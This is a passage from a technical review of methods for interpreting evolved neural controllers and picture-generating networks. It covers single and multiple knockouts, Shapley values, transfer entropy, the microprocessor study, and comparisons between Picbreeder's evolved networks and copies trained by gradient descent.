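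The most informative result came from a hand-wired network with separate parts for climbing, remembering the current direction and combining the two. It worked but sometimes switched late. According to *Wankelmut* (2021), further evolution made it nearly optimal under three of the four fitness functions by adding links between the parts, which made the network less modular. The hand-built modules gave the search a useful start, but a working network without modules might have done the same, and the researchers didn't test one.

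### Recurring circuits in biology

The systems biologist Uri Alon is more hopeful about evolved networks. In *An Introduction to Systems Biology* (2006), he argues that biological networks are built largely from a few small circuits, called network motifs, that occur much more often than in comparable random networks. Researchers can work out what a motif does and then recognise it elsewhere. This knowledge would carry over from one circuit to the next, which labels for individual neurons usually don't.

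One example is the feed-forward loop, in which gene $X$ activates gene $Y$, and gene $Z$ needs both $X$ and $Y$. When $X$ switches on, the product of $Y$ builds up towards a maximum $Y_{max}$ at a rate set by $\alpha$. $Z$ starts only when it reaches a threshold $K$, after a delay of

$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{Y_{max}}{Y_{max}-K}.$$

If $K$ is half the maximum, the delay is about $0.69/\alpha$. The loop filters out signals shorter than this before they affect $Z$, but $Z$ stops as soon as $X$ switches off.

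But the same wiring can do other jobs. If either $X$ or $Y$ is enough to activate $Z$, then $Z$ starts at once and the delay comes when $X$ switches off. If $Y$ suppresses $Z$, the loop can produce a short pulse. A diagram of which gene acts on which would look the same in all three cases, so recognising the motif only narrows down what it might do. The reader still needs to know the strengths and signs of its links.

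Alon's own simulations with Kashtan also suggest that this kind of order depends on the conditions of evolution. Cells evolve in changing environments, and the connections they make use resources. C1 and C2 evolved under a fixed score with no penalty for adding links, so there is less reason to expect a small set of familiar circuits in them.

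## What inspection tools recover from an evolved network

The Sussex group made sense of C1 by recording its units and simplifying its wiring diagram by hand. This approach gets harder as networks grow, so researchers have also borrowed more systematic tools, mostly from neuroscience and game theory. Some involve damaging the network and measuring what it can still do, while others require only recordings of the intact network.

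### What single knockouts miss

Write $v(S)$ for the performance of a network in which only the parts in the set $S$ still work, and $N$ for the set of all parts. A single knockout of part $i$ measures the loss

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

This loss measures the importance of $i$ only if no other part compensates for $i$, which degeneracy allows other parts to do. Suppose a motor runs if it receives a signal from either part A or part B, and a third part, C, has no effect. Performance is 1 if the motor runs and 0 if it doesn't.

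| Parts removed | Performance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

Knocking out A, B or C alone gives a loss of zero, so single knockouts can't show that C is useless while A and B back each other up. Someone who deleted all three parts as idle would stop the motor. Retesting the robot after every deletion, as the Sussex group advises, avoids this mistake because B becomes essential once A is gone. But the simplified diagram then contains only B, and deleting the parts in a different order would have left only A. Testing pairs isn't always enough either, because if three parts back one another up, the motor keeps running after every single or double knockout.

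Hand-built networks can have the same problem. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, designed a ten-neuron network to mislead this kind of analysis. Knocking out one neuron at a time did not reveal the importance of neurons 4 to 6, because they could substitute for one another. Correlating each neuron's activity with the network's performance gave a high score to neuron 9, which had no effect on performance. People who build backups into a network know where they put them, but biologists studying a living system don't have that advantage. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, note that disturbing a single element of such a system often has little visible effect.

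Functional overlap is easier to deal with, at least in principle, because researchers can repeat the knockouts for each task and record what every neuron contributes to it. The resulting list only covers the tasks they think to test, so it would be incomplete if they had never tested Candadai and Izquierdo's agent on pole balancing.

Single knockouts work well for a part that has no backup. Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, reviews an experiment in which agents on a 30-by-30 grid had 150 time steps to find food in one corner while avoiding poison scattered everywhere. Single knockouts helped to reveal a "command neuron", which switched the network from navigating to foraging as soon as the agent had eaten. According to Aharonov-Barki and colleagues, a command neuron appeared in every evolutionary run, although the roles of the other neurons differed. The label therefore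 carries over between runs, but the neuron it applies to has to be found in each network.

### Predicting the effect of several knockouts

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also proposed a way to learn from knockouts of several neurons at once. They give each neuron $i$ a contribution $c_i$ and predict the performance of a damaged network as

$$p = f\left(\sum_i m_i c_i\right),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the neuron is intact and 0 if it isn't, and $f$ is a curve that never falls. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the curve and adjusting the contributions until the predictions stop improving. In the motor example, A and B would each get ½ and C would get 0. The curve would have to reach 1 by the time the sum reaches ½, because one of the two working parts is enough.

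For the ten-neuron network, the researchers fitted the model to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of knockouts. Its predictions for a test set of 230 combinations correlated with measured performance at 0.998. For three evolved foraging controllers, the correlations were between 0.992 and 0.9999. The neurons' contributions also matched what the researchers already knew about these networks. Motor neurons scored near zero in a controller that didn't use feedback from them, and much higher in two that did. On a scale from 0, where all neurons contribute equally, to 1, where a single neuron does everything, the three controllers scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47.

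In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) found that, in evolved agents, contributions estimated from multiple knockouts predicted the effects of new damage significantly better than those estimated from single knockouts.

Even so, this model can fail with only four parts. Suppose a motor needs two signals, one from A or B and another from D or E. It runs with A and D but not with A and B, so D must have a larger contribution than B. It also runs with B and E but not with D and E, so B must have a larger contribution than D. Both can't be true, whatever curve the model uses. Ruppin reports that some more complex evolved controllers did need contributions for groups of neurons as well as for single ones, and calls the traditional search for a distinct region behind each task "a gross oversimplification".

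### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Another way to combine the results is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in his work on game theory in the 1950s. It divides what a team achieves among its members according to what each one adds. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, used it to divide a network's performance among its parts.

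To calculate it, start with every part removed, put the parts back one at a time in some order, and note how much each one changes performance when it returns. The Shapley value of a part is its average change over all possible orders:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ is one of the $n!$ orders, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in that order.

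In the motor example, whichever of A and B is restored first starts the motor and gets a credit of 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. C never adds anything, so its value is 0. The values add up to the performance of the intact network, and the backups no longer look the same as the unused part.

They do look the same as two parts that the motor needs together. In that case the credit goes to whichever comes back second, which again gives ½ each. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, describe an interaction term that separates the two cases:

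$$I_{AB} = \gamma_{(AB)} - \gamma_{A,\,\text{no}\,B} - \gamma_{B,\,\text{no}\,A}.$$

The first term is the value of A and B treated as one part, and the other two are the value of A when B is missing and the value of B when A is missing.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either A or B runs the motor | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| the motor needs both | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | +1 |
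| A runs the motor, B is unused | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |

A negative interaction shows that the contributions of two parts overlap, but not whether the parts are identical copies or different circuits. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman's measure of degeneracy has the same limitation.

### A counting circuit among 100 connections

In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin made the foraging task harder. To eat, an agent had to stand still on the food for an exact number of steps and close its mouth on the last one. The agent's ten neurons had 100 connections among themselves, and the researchers thought it almost impossible to find the counting circuit by inspecting them.

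They estimated Shapley values for the connections of one agent that waited seven steps. They replaced a connection's signal with random firing at the same average rate instead of cutting the connection. They did this only while the agent stood on food, so that the damage didn't affect how it searched. They measured performance as the number of food items the agent ate divided by the number it reached.

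Only four of the ten neurons turned out to matter for counting. Three of them were motor neurons, for moving forward, turning right and controlling the mouth, so a reader who labelled neurons by their outputs would have missed most of the counting circuit. Recordings then showed how it worked. The food signal activates neuron 4, which excites neuron 7. Neuron 7 keeps 43% of its voltage from one step to the next, so a constant input $u$ raises the voltage towards

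$$\frac{u}{1-0.43} \approx 1.75\,u.$$

An input too weak to make the neuron fire immediately can therefore make it fire after a few steps. Neuron 7 fires at the sixth step and shuts off neuron 4 at the seventh, and the agent closes its mouth and eats.

The same agent shows that activity can be a poor guide to importance. Neuron 7's ability to accumulate voltage changed its firing in only about 3% of the agent's time steps, but removing that ability harmed the agent more than removing it from any other neuron. In neurons 5 and 8, accumulated voltage affected firing most often but made little difference to the agent's success.

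In *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), Keinan, Ruppin and their colleagues used faster versions of the method on foraging controllers with up to 100 elements. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extended the method to measure contributions to each element of a network's output, such as each pixel of a generated face, instead of to a single score. In a robot, this could measure a neuron's contribution to each motor command instead of to the whole trial, which would make it easier to see when the neuron matters.

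### A neuron that can go, with a connection that can't

Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and compared single knockouts with Shapley values. The network had 19 neurons and 51 active connections. It was a weak player but had clearly learned something, with an average score of 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person.

In the single knockouts, cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Yet removing neuron 0 and all eleven of its connections, including that one, did almost no harm.

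Neuron 0 stands for "no action". An input neuron labelled −4 excites it, and an inhibitory connection to itself limits its activity. Without that inhibition, neuron 0 becomes too active and outcompetes the neurons for other actions, so the player keeps choosing to do nothing. Removing the whole neuron doesn't cause this problem, because it also removes the input from neuron −4.

To see what Shapley values make of this, we can simplify and score normal play as 1 and the frozen player as 0.

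| Self-connection | Input from neuron −4 | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| cut | intact | 0 |
| intact | cut | 1 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

Restoring the self-connection changes nothing if it comes first but raises performance from 0 to 1 if it comes after the input, so its Shapley value is ½. Restoring the input lowers performance by 1 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so its value is −½. The interaction between the two is +1. Fakhar and Hilgetag's measurements have the same signs. The self-connection had the highest value, the input had a large negative one, and the pair had the strongest positive interaction.

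Evolution kept the harmful input and added a connection that cancels it, although simply removing the input would have been a better solution. A person reading the wiring might look for the input's benefit, when the only thing to explain is why it is still there.

The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important, although the player manages just as well without it. This can happen because the analysis restores parts in random order. On average, half of the other parts are still missing when a given part is restored, so its value depends a lot on the behavior of badly damaged networks. A single knockout is more useful for finding out which neuron a robot can do without. Fakhar and Hilgetag also caution that Shapley values don't reveal mechanisms. They show where to look, but explaining the mechanism requires recordings or a dynamical analysis of how the network's state changes.

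### How the cost grows

Computing an exact Shapley value requires testing every combination of parts, and a network with $n$ parts has $2^n$ combinations. Estimating the value from randomly sampled orders of the parts takes far fewer tests, about $n$ per order.

| What the researchers remove | Parts | Pairs | All combinations | Tests for 1,000 sampled orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neurons of the counting agent | 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
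| neurons of the Space Invaders player | 19 | 171 | 524,288 | 19,000 |
| connections of the Space Invaders player | 51 | 1,275 | $2.3 \times 10^{15}$ | 51,000 |
| connections within the counting agent | 100 | 4,950 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 100,000 |

With ten neurons, testing every combination takes less computation than sampling 1,000 orders, but with 100 connections it is infeasible. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for both neurons and connections, around 70,000 combinations. The network played 16 games for each combination, so analyzing this one small network took more than a million games.

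Sampling also leaves some error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Estimating interactions takes even more computation, because each pair needs several Shapley values. For interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag cut their sample to 100 orders and considered only the most extreme results.

### Finding connections in recordings

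Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo compared circle trials and line trials using transfer entropy, which requires no damage to the network. It measures, in bits, how much one neuron's past improves a prediction of another's next state when the second neuron's own past is already known. Treating this as a measure of influence assumes that each source neuron can be judged separately from the others that affect the same target.

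In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) calculated what happens when two inputs, $X$ and $Y$, jointly set an output $Z$. Each input is on half the time, independently of the other, and $Z$ doesn't depend on its own past.

| Rule for $Z$ | Uncertainty of $Z$ | From $X$ | From $Y$ | Not accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
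| copy $X$ | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $X$ AND $Y$ | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| $X$ XOR $Y$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The XOR output $Z$ is 1 if exactly one of the inputs $X$ and $Y$ is 1. If we know only that $X$ is 1, $Z$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because $Y$ is. The same is true if $X$ is 0. So each input scores zero, even though flipping either one always flips the output. A knockout would detect both inputs, because fixing either one at 0 makes the output wrong half of the time.

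Considering $X$ and $Y$ together recovers the full bit. But Tehrani-Saleh and Adami note that measures for groups of neurons need far more data, and that the computation they require may grow exponentially, as it does for knockouts.

Duplicate signals cause the opposite error. Suppose that neurons A and B both carry the same sensor reading, which changes at random from step to step, but only A connects to the motor. Both predict the motor's next state perfectly, so B scores a full bit for a connection that doesn't exist. Measuring only what B adds once A is known correctly gives zero, but if both neurons drive the motor, the same measurement gives zero for each of them. Because A and B always match, recordings can't show which of them connect to the motor, however long the recordings are.

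### Two tasks, 169 circuits

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved Markov brains on two tasks, with 100 populations for each, to find out how often such errors occur. The first task was the motion detection that Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues had used in 2018. In the second, two sensors stood for ears, and the network had to use the delay between them to identify which of five directions a sound came from.

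They recorded every neuron of the successful circuits in all possible trials and counted any transfer entropy above zero as a connection. They then compared the results with a map of true influences derived from each network's wiring and complete logic. They acknowledge that this map is only an approximation, because even full knowledge of a circuit doesn't make every influence obvious.

| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
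|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits from 100 populations | 98 | 71 |
| True influences found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| True influences missed | 30.2% | 19.1% |
| Other pairs wrongly reported as influences | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Average correct reports per circuit | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Average false reports per circuit | 15.2 | 34.4 |

The rates of false reports look low because most neurons don't influence each other. Sixteen neurons form 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron with itself, and in a typical motion detector only about 19 of these were true influences. Based on the averages, 54% of the reported influences were false in motion detection and 62% in sound localisation. Some of the false influences ran backwards through the circuit, which can happen when a signal repeats regularly.

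Tehrani-Saleh and Adami also calculated that the rules of the essential gates would hide about 29% of the information from transfer entropy in motion detection and 38% in sound localisation. The share of true influences found was still higher in sound localisation. This is possible because an AND gate only lowers a connection's score, and any score above zero counted as a find. Requiring a higher score would remove some false reports but also lose some correct ones.

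These results came from nearly ideal conditions. The neurons had no noise, and the researchers could record all of them and knew that each influence took exactly one time step. Results from noisy controllers, or from recordings of only some neurons, would probably be worse. The difference that Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo found between circle and line trials is still a real difference in activity, but an individual link in one of their effective networks needs to be checked against the wiring, or tested with a knockout, before anyone treats it as an influence.

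### The same tools on a hand-built chip

If these tools also fail on a device that people designed, evolution isn't the only reason they fail. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried them on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. An earlier project had reconstructed the chip's wiring from microscope photographs. The resulting simulation of 3,510 transistors was accurate enough to run old video games.

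Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| all three games still start | 1,565 |
| one game fails | 186 |
| two games fail | 200 |
| all three games fail | 1,560 |

Someone unfamiliar with the chip might conclude that it contains "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that many programs can use. This is another example of functional overlap, which here the chip's designers intended.

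"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied Granger causality, a measure closely related to transfer entropy, to the combined activity of five regions of a chip running video games. The method correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Other methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but explained little. For example, a few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those shown had any direct role in setting it.

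### How much the design documents contribute

Engineers do understand this chip. Jonas and Kording point out that engineers have a name for each module, know which area it covers, and know how its outputs depend on its inputs. Many students could describe several ways to build the same module. Without such knowledge, the complete wiring diagram and a recording of every transistor weren't enough to explain the chip. Much of its readability therefore comes from knowing what its designers intended. Jonas and Kording suggest that merely knowing the chip contained adders would have helped, because they could have searched for them.

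The documents are useful partly because the chip has parts that match their descriptions. An adder does the same job in all three games, so one description covers every use. No unit of C1 has the job of finding the centre, so an equally thorough document on C1 would explain less.

The comparison is also limited because the chip has more than 200 times as many parts as C1, and starting a game is a crude test that uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording used only single knockouts, and they describe their study as a check on the naive use of these methods. They expect knockouts would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can run similarly narrow tests on evolved agents, as Saggie-Wexler and colleagues did by disturbing connections only while the agent stood on food.

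Evolved controllers also come with their own records. The fitness function defines what the whole network is for, though not what any part does. A computer can also store every ancestor, which allowed Calabretta and colleagues to find the mutations that gave two copies of a module different jobs. But this history can mislead anyone who studies only the early generations. For example, unit 2 may well have been just a collision detector, as its label suggests, in the first generations of C1's line.

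## Is evolution the cause? Comparison with networks trained by gradient descent

As the microprocessor showed, a system can be hard to read without having evolved. The search that produced C1 and C2 optimized one fixed score, and nobody planned what any part would do. These two features could also explain their tangled wiring. To find out which of these matters, researchers need to compare networks that do the same thing but arose in different ways. The closest they have come is with small networks that draw pictures.

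### Networks that people bred for their pictures

Picbreeder was a website where visitors evolved pictures. It showed 15 pictures at a time. The visitor picked one or more they liked as parents, and the site mutated the networks that generated them to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue evolving it. Some visitors arrived with a particular picture in mind, but the site as a whole was an example of open-ended search, which keeps following interesting results without a single fixed target.

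Every picture has its own network. For each pixel, the network receives the horizontal position $x$, the vertical position $y$, the distance $d$ from the centre and a constant, and it outputs the pixel's colour. Its units apply various functions, such as sine waves and bell curves, to their inputs. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a unit or a link.

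Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared three of these networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, with copies trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces a measured error.

1. They rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computes. Where a link skipped several layers, they added units that pass the signal on unaltered.
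2. They kept the layers and the types of unit, linked every unit to all units in the next layer, and gave all the links random weights.
3. They trained this network for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel in the evolved picture.

The copies look practically identical to the originals. The first step was necessary because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train the skull network with its original, irregular wiring.

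### What each neuron draws

The inputs are positions on a flat surface, so Kumar and colleagues could show everything a neuron does as an image by colouring each position according to the neuron's activity there. An image like this can't show everything a neuron in C1 does, because the neuron's activity also depends on what the robot sensed earlier.

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The layered network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and its other neurons repeat patterns from earlier layers. The copy made by gradient descent has many more patterns, most of them irregular, and their left and right halves match only in the finished picture, after twelve layers. The evolved apple network likewise builds the stem and the body separately and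 then combines them, whereas its copy mixes them throughout.

Kumar and colleagues call the tidy arrangement a unified factored representation. "Unified" means that the network has a single mechanism for each important concept, and "factored" means that mechanisms for independent things don't interfere with one another. The opposite is a fractured entangled representation, where the information about one concept is split into disconnected pieces, and those pieces affect things that should be independent of them. The researchers treat a unified factored representation as an ideal that the evolved networks approach.

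Fracture resembles degeneracy in that different circuits do the same kind of job, but the circuits can't back each other up. If the circuit for the left half of the copied skull fails, the circuit for the right half can't draw the left half.

### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture after each change, a procedure they call a weight sweep. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Similar changes to the copies trained by gradient descent mostly distort the picture and break its symmetry.

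A simplified example shows why two networks with the same output can react so differently. Suppose the brightness of a picture should be $2x^2$, which is symmetric about the centre. One network has a neuron with activity $x^2$ and a link of strength 2. The other adds the activities of two lopsided neurons, $h_1 = x^2 + x$ and $h_2 = x^2 - x$. We then strengthen one link in each network by 10%.

| Network | Original output | Output after the change | At $x=-1$ | At $x=1$ |
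|---|---|---|---|---|
| one symmetrical neuron | $2x^2$ | $2.2x^2$ | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| two lopsided neurons | $2x^2$ | $2.1x^2 + 0.1x$ | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The second network is symmetrical only because two errors cancel exactly, and almost any change spoils the cancellation. A neuron that receives only symmetrical patterns produces a symmetrical pattern whatever its weights are. The real skull isn't perfectly symmetrical, so some asymmetrical signals must reach the network's output, but most of the network uses the safer method of combining only symmetrical patterns.

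Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print. They say they looked for flattering but broadly typical examples from both kinds of network, and they published the complete set online. But they compared the networks by eye and don't report a numerical score for how orderly each one is.

### Could the order be hidden?

Half the sum of the lopsided neurons in the example is $x^2$ and half their difference is $x$, so the right combination of them recovers the symmetrical pattern. The network that produces the copied skull could likewise have an orderly structure that doesn't show in single neurons.

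To check this, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces the neurons of a layer with the combinations that account for most of the variation in their activity. This made the copy's patterns slightly more orderly, but they remained far from the evolved network's. They then changed whole columns of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation of the layer. The evolved network's skull stayed symmetrical and recognisable, while the copy's again lost its shape.

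The random sweeps are less conclusive than Kumar and colleagues suggest. They do make it unlikely that the copy is simply a rotated version of the evolved network, because any mixture of symmetrical patterns is also symmetrical. But the two lopsided neurons would fail the same test even though a tidy combination of them exists, because a random change nearly always includes some of the lopsided part, so the copy could still contain some hidden order. The principal component analysis and the many fine, erratic patterns in the copy that look nothing like a skull are better evidence that it doesn't contain much.

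Kumar and colleagues also trained networks with only rectified linear units (ReLUs), standard units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. The networks for all three pictures were again disorganised, so the unusual mix of sine waves and bell curves wasn't responsible for the disorganisation either. In the skull network, the middle layers contained skull-like shapes overlaid with erratic patterns that cancelled out by the final layer.

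### Reuse that helps a reader and reuse that doesn't

Functional overlap made the agent that catches circles and balances a pole harder to read, but the evolved skull is easy to read partly because it reuses so much. A symmetrical neuron in the skull network contributes to both eyes and both sides of the jaw in the same way, so a reader only has to work out what it does once.

The copied apple shows the harmful kind of reuse. A weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem, and the stem's colour changes along with the background. These effects are unrelated, so understanding one doesn't help explain the others.

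A practical way to tell the two apart is to check whether one short description covers everything the part is used for. Such a description easily covers the adders in the microprocessor, but it covers the interneurons of the pole-balancing agent for only part of each trial. Unit 2 in C1 is borderline because either light or touch can trigger it.

### Evolution towards a fixed picture

Kumar and colleagues expect evolution to produce disordered networks too when it selects for one fixed goal, and they cite an experiment that ran Picbreeder's own algorithm with targets. They don't conclude from the skull experiment that evolution produces order and gradient descent produces disorder.

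Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six grey-scale pictures that visitors had bred on the site as targets. They replaced the visitors with a formula that scored each candidate by how closely its pixels matched the target's. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15. In the table below, the figures for successful runs are averages, and those in brackets are for the original pictures.

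| Target | Successful runs | Generations | Functions in the network | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 18 (10) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | none | – (5) | – (9) | – (12) |
| Butterfly | none | – (90) | – (25) | – (75) |
| Skull | none | – (74) | – (23) | – (57) |

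Woolley and Stanley blame the scoring. A formula that rewards resemblance favours any small change that makes one part of the picture look more like the target, and the structure added by each change accumulates into a patchwork. The ancestors of the original skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so they would have scored too low to survive under such a formula, but visitors kept them because they liked the pictures. According to Kumar and colleagues, left-right symmetry appeared in this line between generations 20 and 36, well before the skull did, and later additions built on it.

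The evidence on network size is weaker than it seems. Woolley and Stanley print the final networks from half of the runs, and all have 12 to 27 functions, whatever the target. The failed skull networks have 22 to 29 connections, only about half as many as the original. Thousands of generations with these mutation settings may simply produce networks of about that size. Woolley and Stanley also count parts without looking at what each neuron draws, so their results don't show whether the larger networks are fractured.

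The failures on harder pictures are also difficult to interpret, because the researchers chose the targets after Picbreeder had found them. A second community of visitors probably wouldn't find the same skull either. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding it again from scratch is virtually impossible, even for a person. But this doesn't easily explain the failures on the simplest target, which came from a random starting network with five connections. 6 of 20 runs still missed it. When the researchers supplied the right wiring and evolved only the weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. The formula could therefore guide the weights well enough, but runs failed more often when evolution also had to find the structure. Similarly, in the motion-detection experiments, a neat hand-written circuit gained extra gates when it evolved under a fixed score.

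If we arrange the experiments by search method and goal, one combination is missing.

| | One fixed target | No fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | larger networks or failure (Woolley and Stanley) | orderly networks (Picbreeder) |
| Gradient descent | disorderly networks (Kumar and colleagues) | no established method |

Evolution appears in both the better and the worse results, so evolution alone isn't enough to cause disorder. Having a fixed target fits the pattern better, but the target's role remains uncertain because the two evolutionary experiments also differ in who did the selecting. People tend to like symmetry and may have unknowingly favoured pictures from orderly networks. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) re-created Picbreeder with vision-language models, which can interpret images, in place of the visitors. Its aim was to reproduce the original conditions,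 not the quality of the networks, so it doesn't settle whether human taste was essential.

The absence of a designer isn't a sufficient cause either. Visitors chose pictures, and nobody decided that the skull network should have symmetrical neurons.

Only three detailed comparisons exist, all using small networks whose pictures make order easy to see. Kumar and colleagues also mention a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that Picbreeder networks commonly had weights that controlled one meaningful feature. None of these networks has a body, a memory or feedback loops, and nobody in these studies bred a robot controller by taste. C1 and C2 evolved under a fixed score, so their disorder is consistent with the picture experiments, but those experiments don't prove that the score caused it.

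### How much the wiring contributes

The evolved skull network and its copy have the same layers. The evolved network has 57 connections, whereas the copy could use every link between neighbouring layers. The evolved network may therefore be easier to read partly because it is sparse.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, replaced the adjustable weights with random ones and trained them by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many neurons developed symmetrical patterns, though the result was fragile and never as orderly as the original. This goes further than the three failed attempts by Kumar and colleagues and suggests that evolved wiring preserves some of the order even after its weights are replaced.

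They also found a way to make gradient descent produce such wiring. They trained a dense network, and wherever two neurons in the same layer had very similar patterns, they removed one. They then retrained the rest and repeated the process. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons' patterns became clearer and more symmetrical. Other pruning methods left the same number of weights but no comparable order, so it matters which links remain. For each picture, order peaked at a particular number of layers.

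To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. Ordinary pruning methods scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple. The new method always scored above zero, though its weakest version scored only 0.05 on the skull. But a weight with no effect on the picture also passes, so a high score can reflect idle weights as well as meaningful ones.

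Their theoretical explanation is that wide networks have many more ways to draw a picture messily than neatly. For a network with $L$ layers of $W$ neurons and a picture that needs $P$ reusable parts, they put an upper limit on the share of neat solutions:

$$\rho \le \frac{W!}{(W-P)!\;W^{P(L-1)}}.$$

With two parts and three layers, the limit is 4.7% for four neurons per layer and 1.4% for eight. They also claim that the share approaches 100% in the smallest suitable network, so gradient descent has to find a neat solution there. An upper limit can't show that the share is high, and sometimes it shows that the share is low. For seven parts with two inputs each, their smallest suitable network has three layers of 14 neurons, and the formula allows at most about 1.6 in a billion solutions to be neat. The experiments are more convincing than this part of the theory.

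### Gradient descent with a second goal

Gradient descent can also produce more orderly patterns without pruning. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly while a second network measured how regular their neurons' patterns were. The second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO), is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. In one version, it compressed each neuron's whole pattern into two numbers, together with information about the neuron's layer and type.

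Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the researchers added the reconstruction error to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat r_k - r_k\rVert^2.$$

Here $r_k$ is the pattern of neuron $k$ over $n$ pixels, $\hat r_k$ is its reconstruction, and $K$ is the number of neurons. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much regularity counts. The researchers started it at zero, so that the network could first learn roughly what to draw, and then raised it to 0.1. They also rescaled every pattern to the same average and spread, because the network could otherwise have reduced the error by making its neurons less active.

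The autoencoder also learned during training, but only from the quarter of each pattern it already reconstructed best. If it had learned from whole patterns, it might have adapted to the irregular ones instead of pushing the drawing network to remove them.

In the successful runs, more neurons drew symmetrical patterns or recognisable parts of the butterfly. The results depended on the random starting weights, and both networks that Sheppard and colleagues present in detail drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than an ordinary network. Many neurons in the version described above also had nearly the same pattern, so it was still noticeably more redundant than the evolved network. As with the skull, the evidence for order is mainly pictures.

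Still, gradient descent towards a fixed picture can produce more order than it did in the original comparison if the training also rewards order. A connection cost had a similar effect on some evolved networks. Neither search method seems to produce much order when only the output is rewarded.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether regular patterns help with learning. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. Such networks can memorise their training problems long before they suddenly start to solve new ones, which researchers call grokking. With a standard penalty on large weights, the typical run took 98,000 steps to solve 99% of the new problems. With the best version of the added loss, it took 8,000 steps, or 38,000 when the autoencoder learned from all patterns instead of the most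 regular ones. This is good evidence that the added loss can speed up generalisation, but it is not evidence about whether a person would find the faster network easier to explain.

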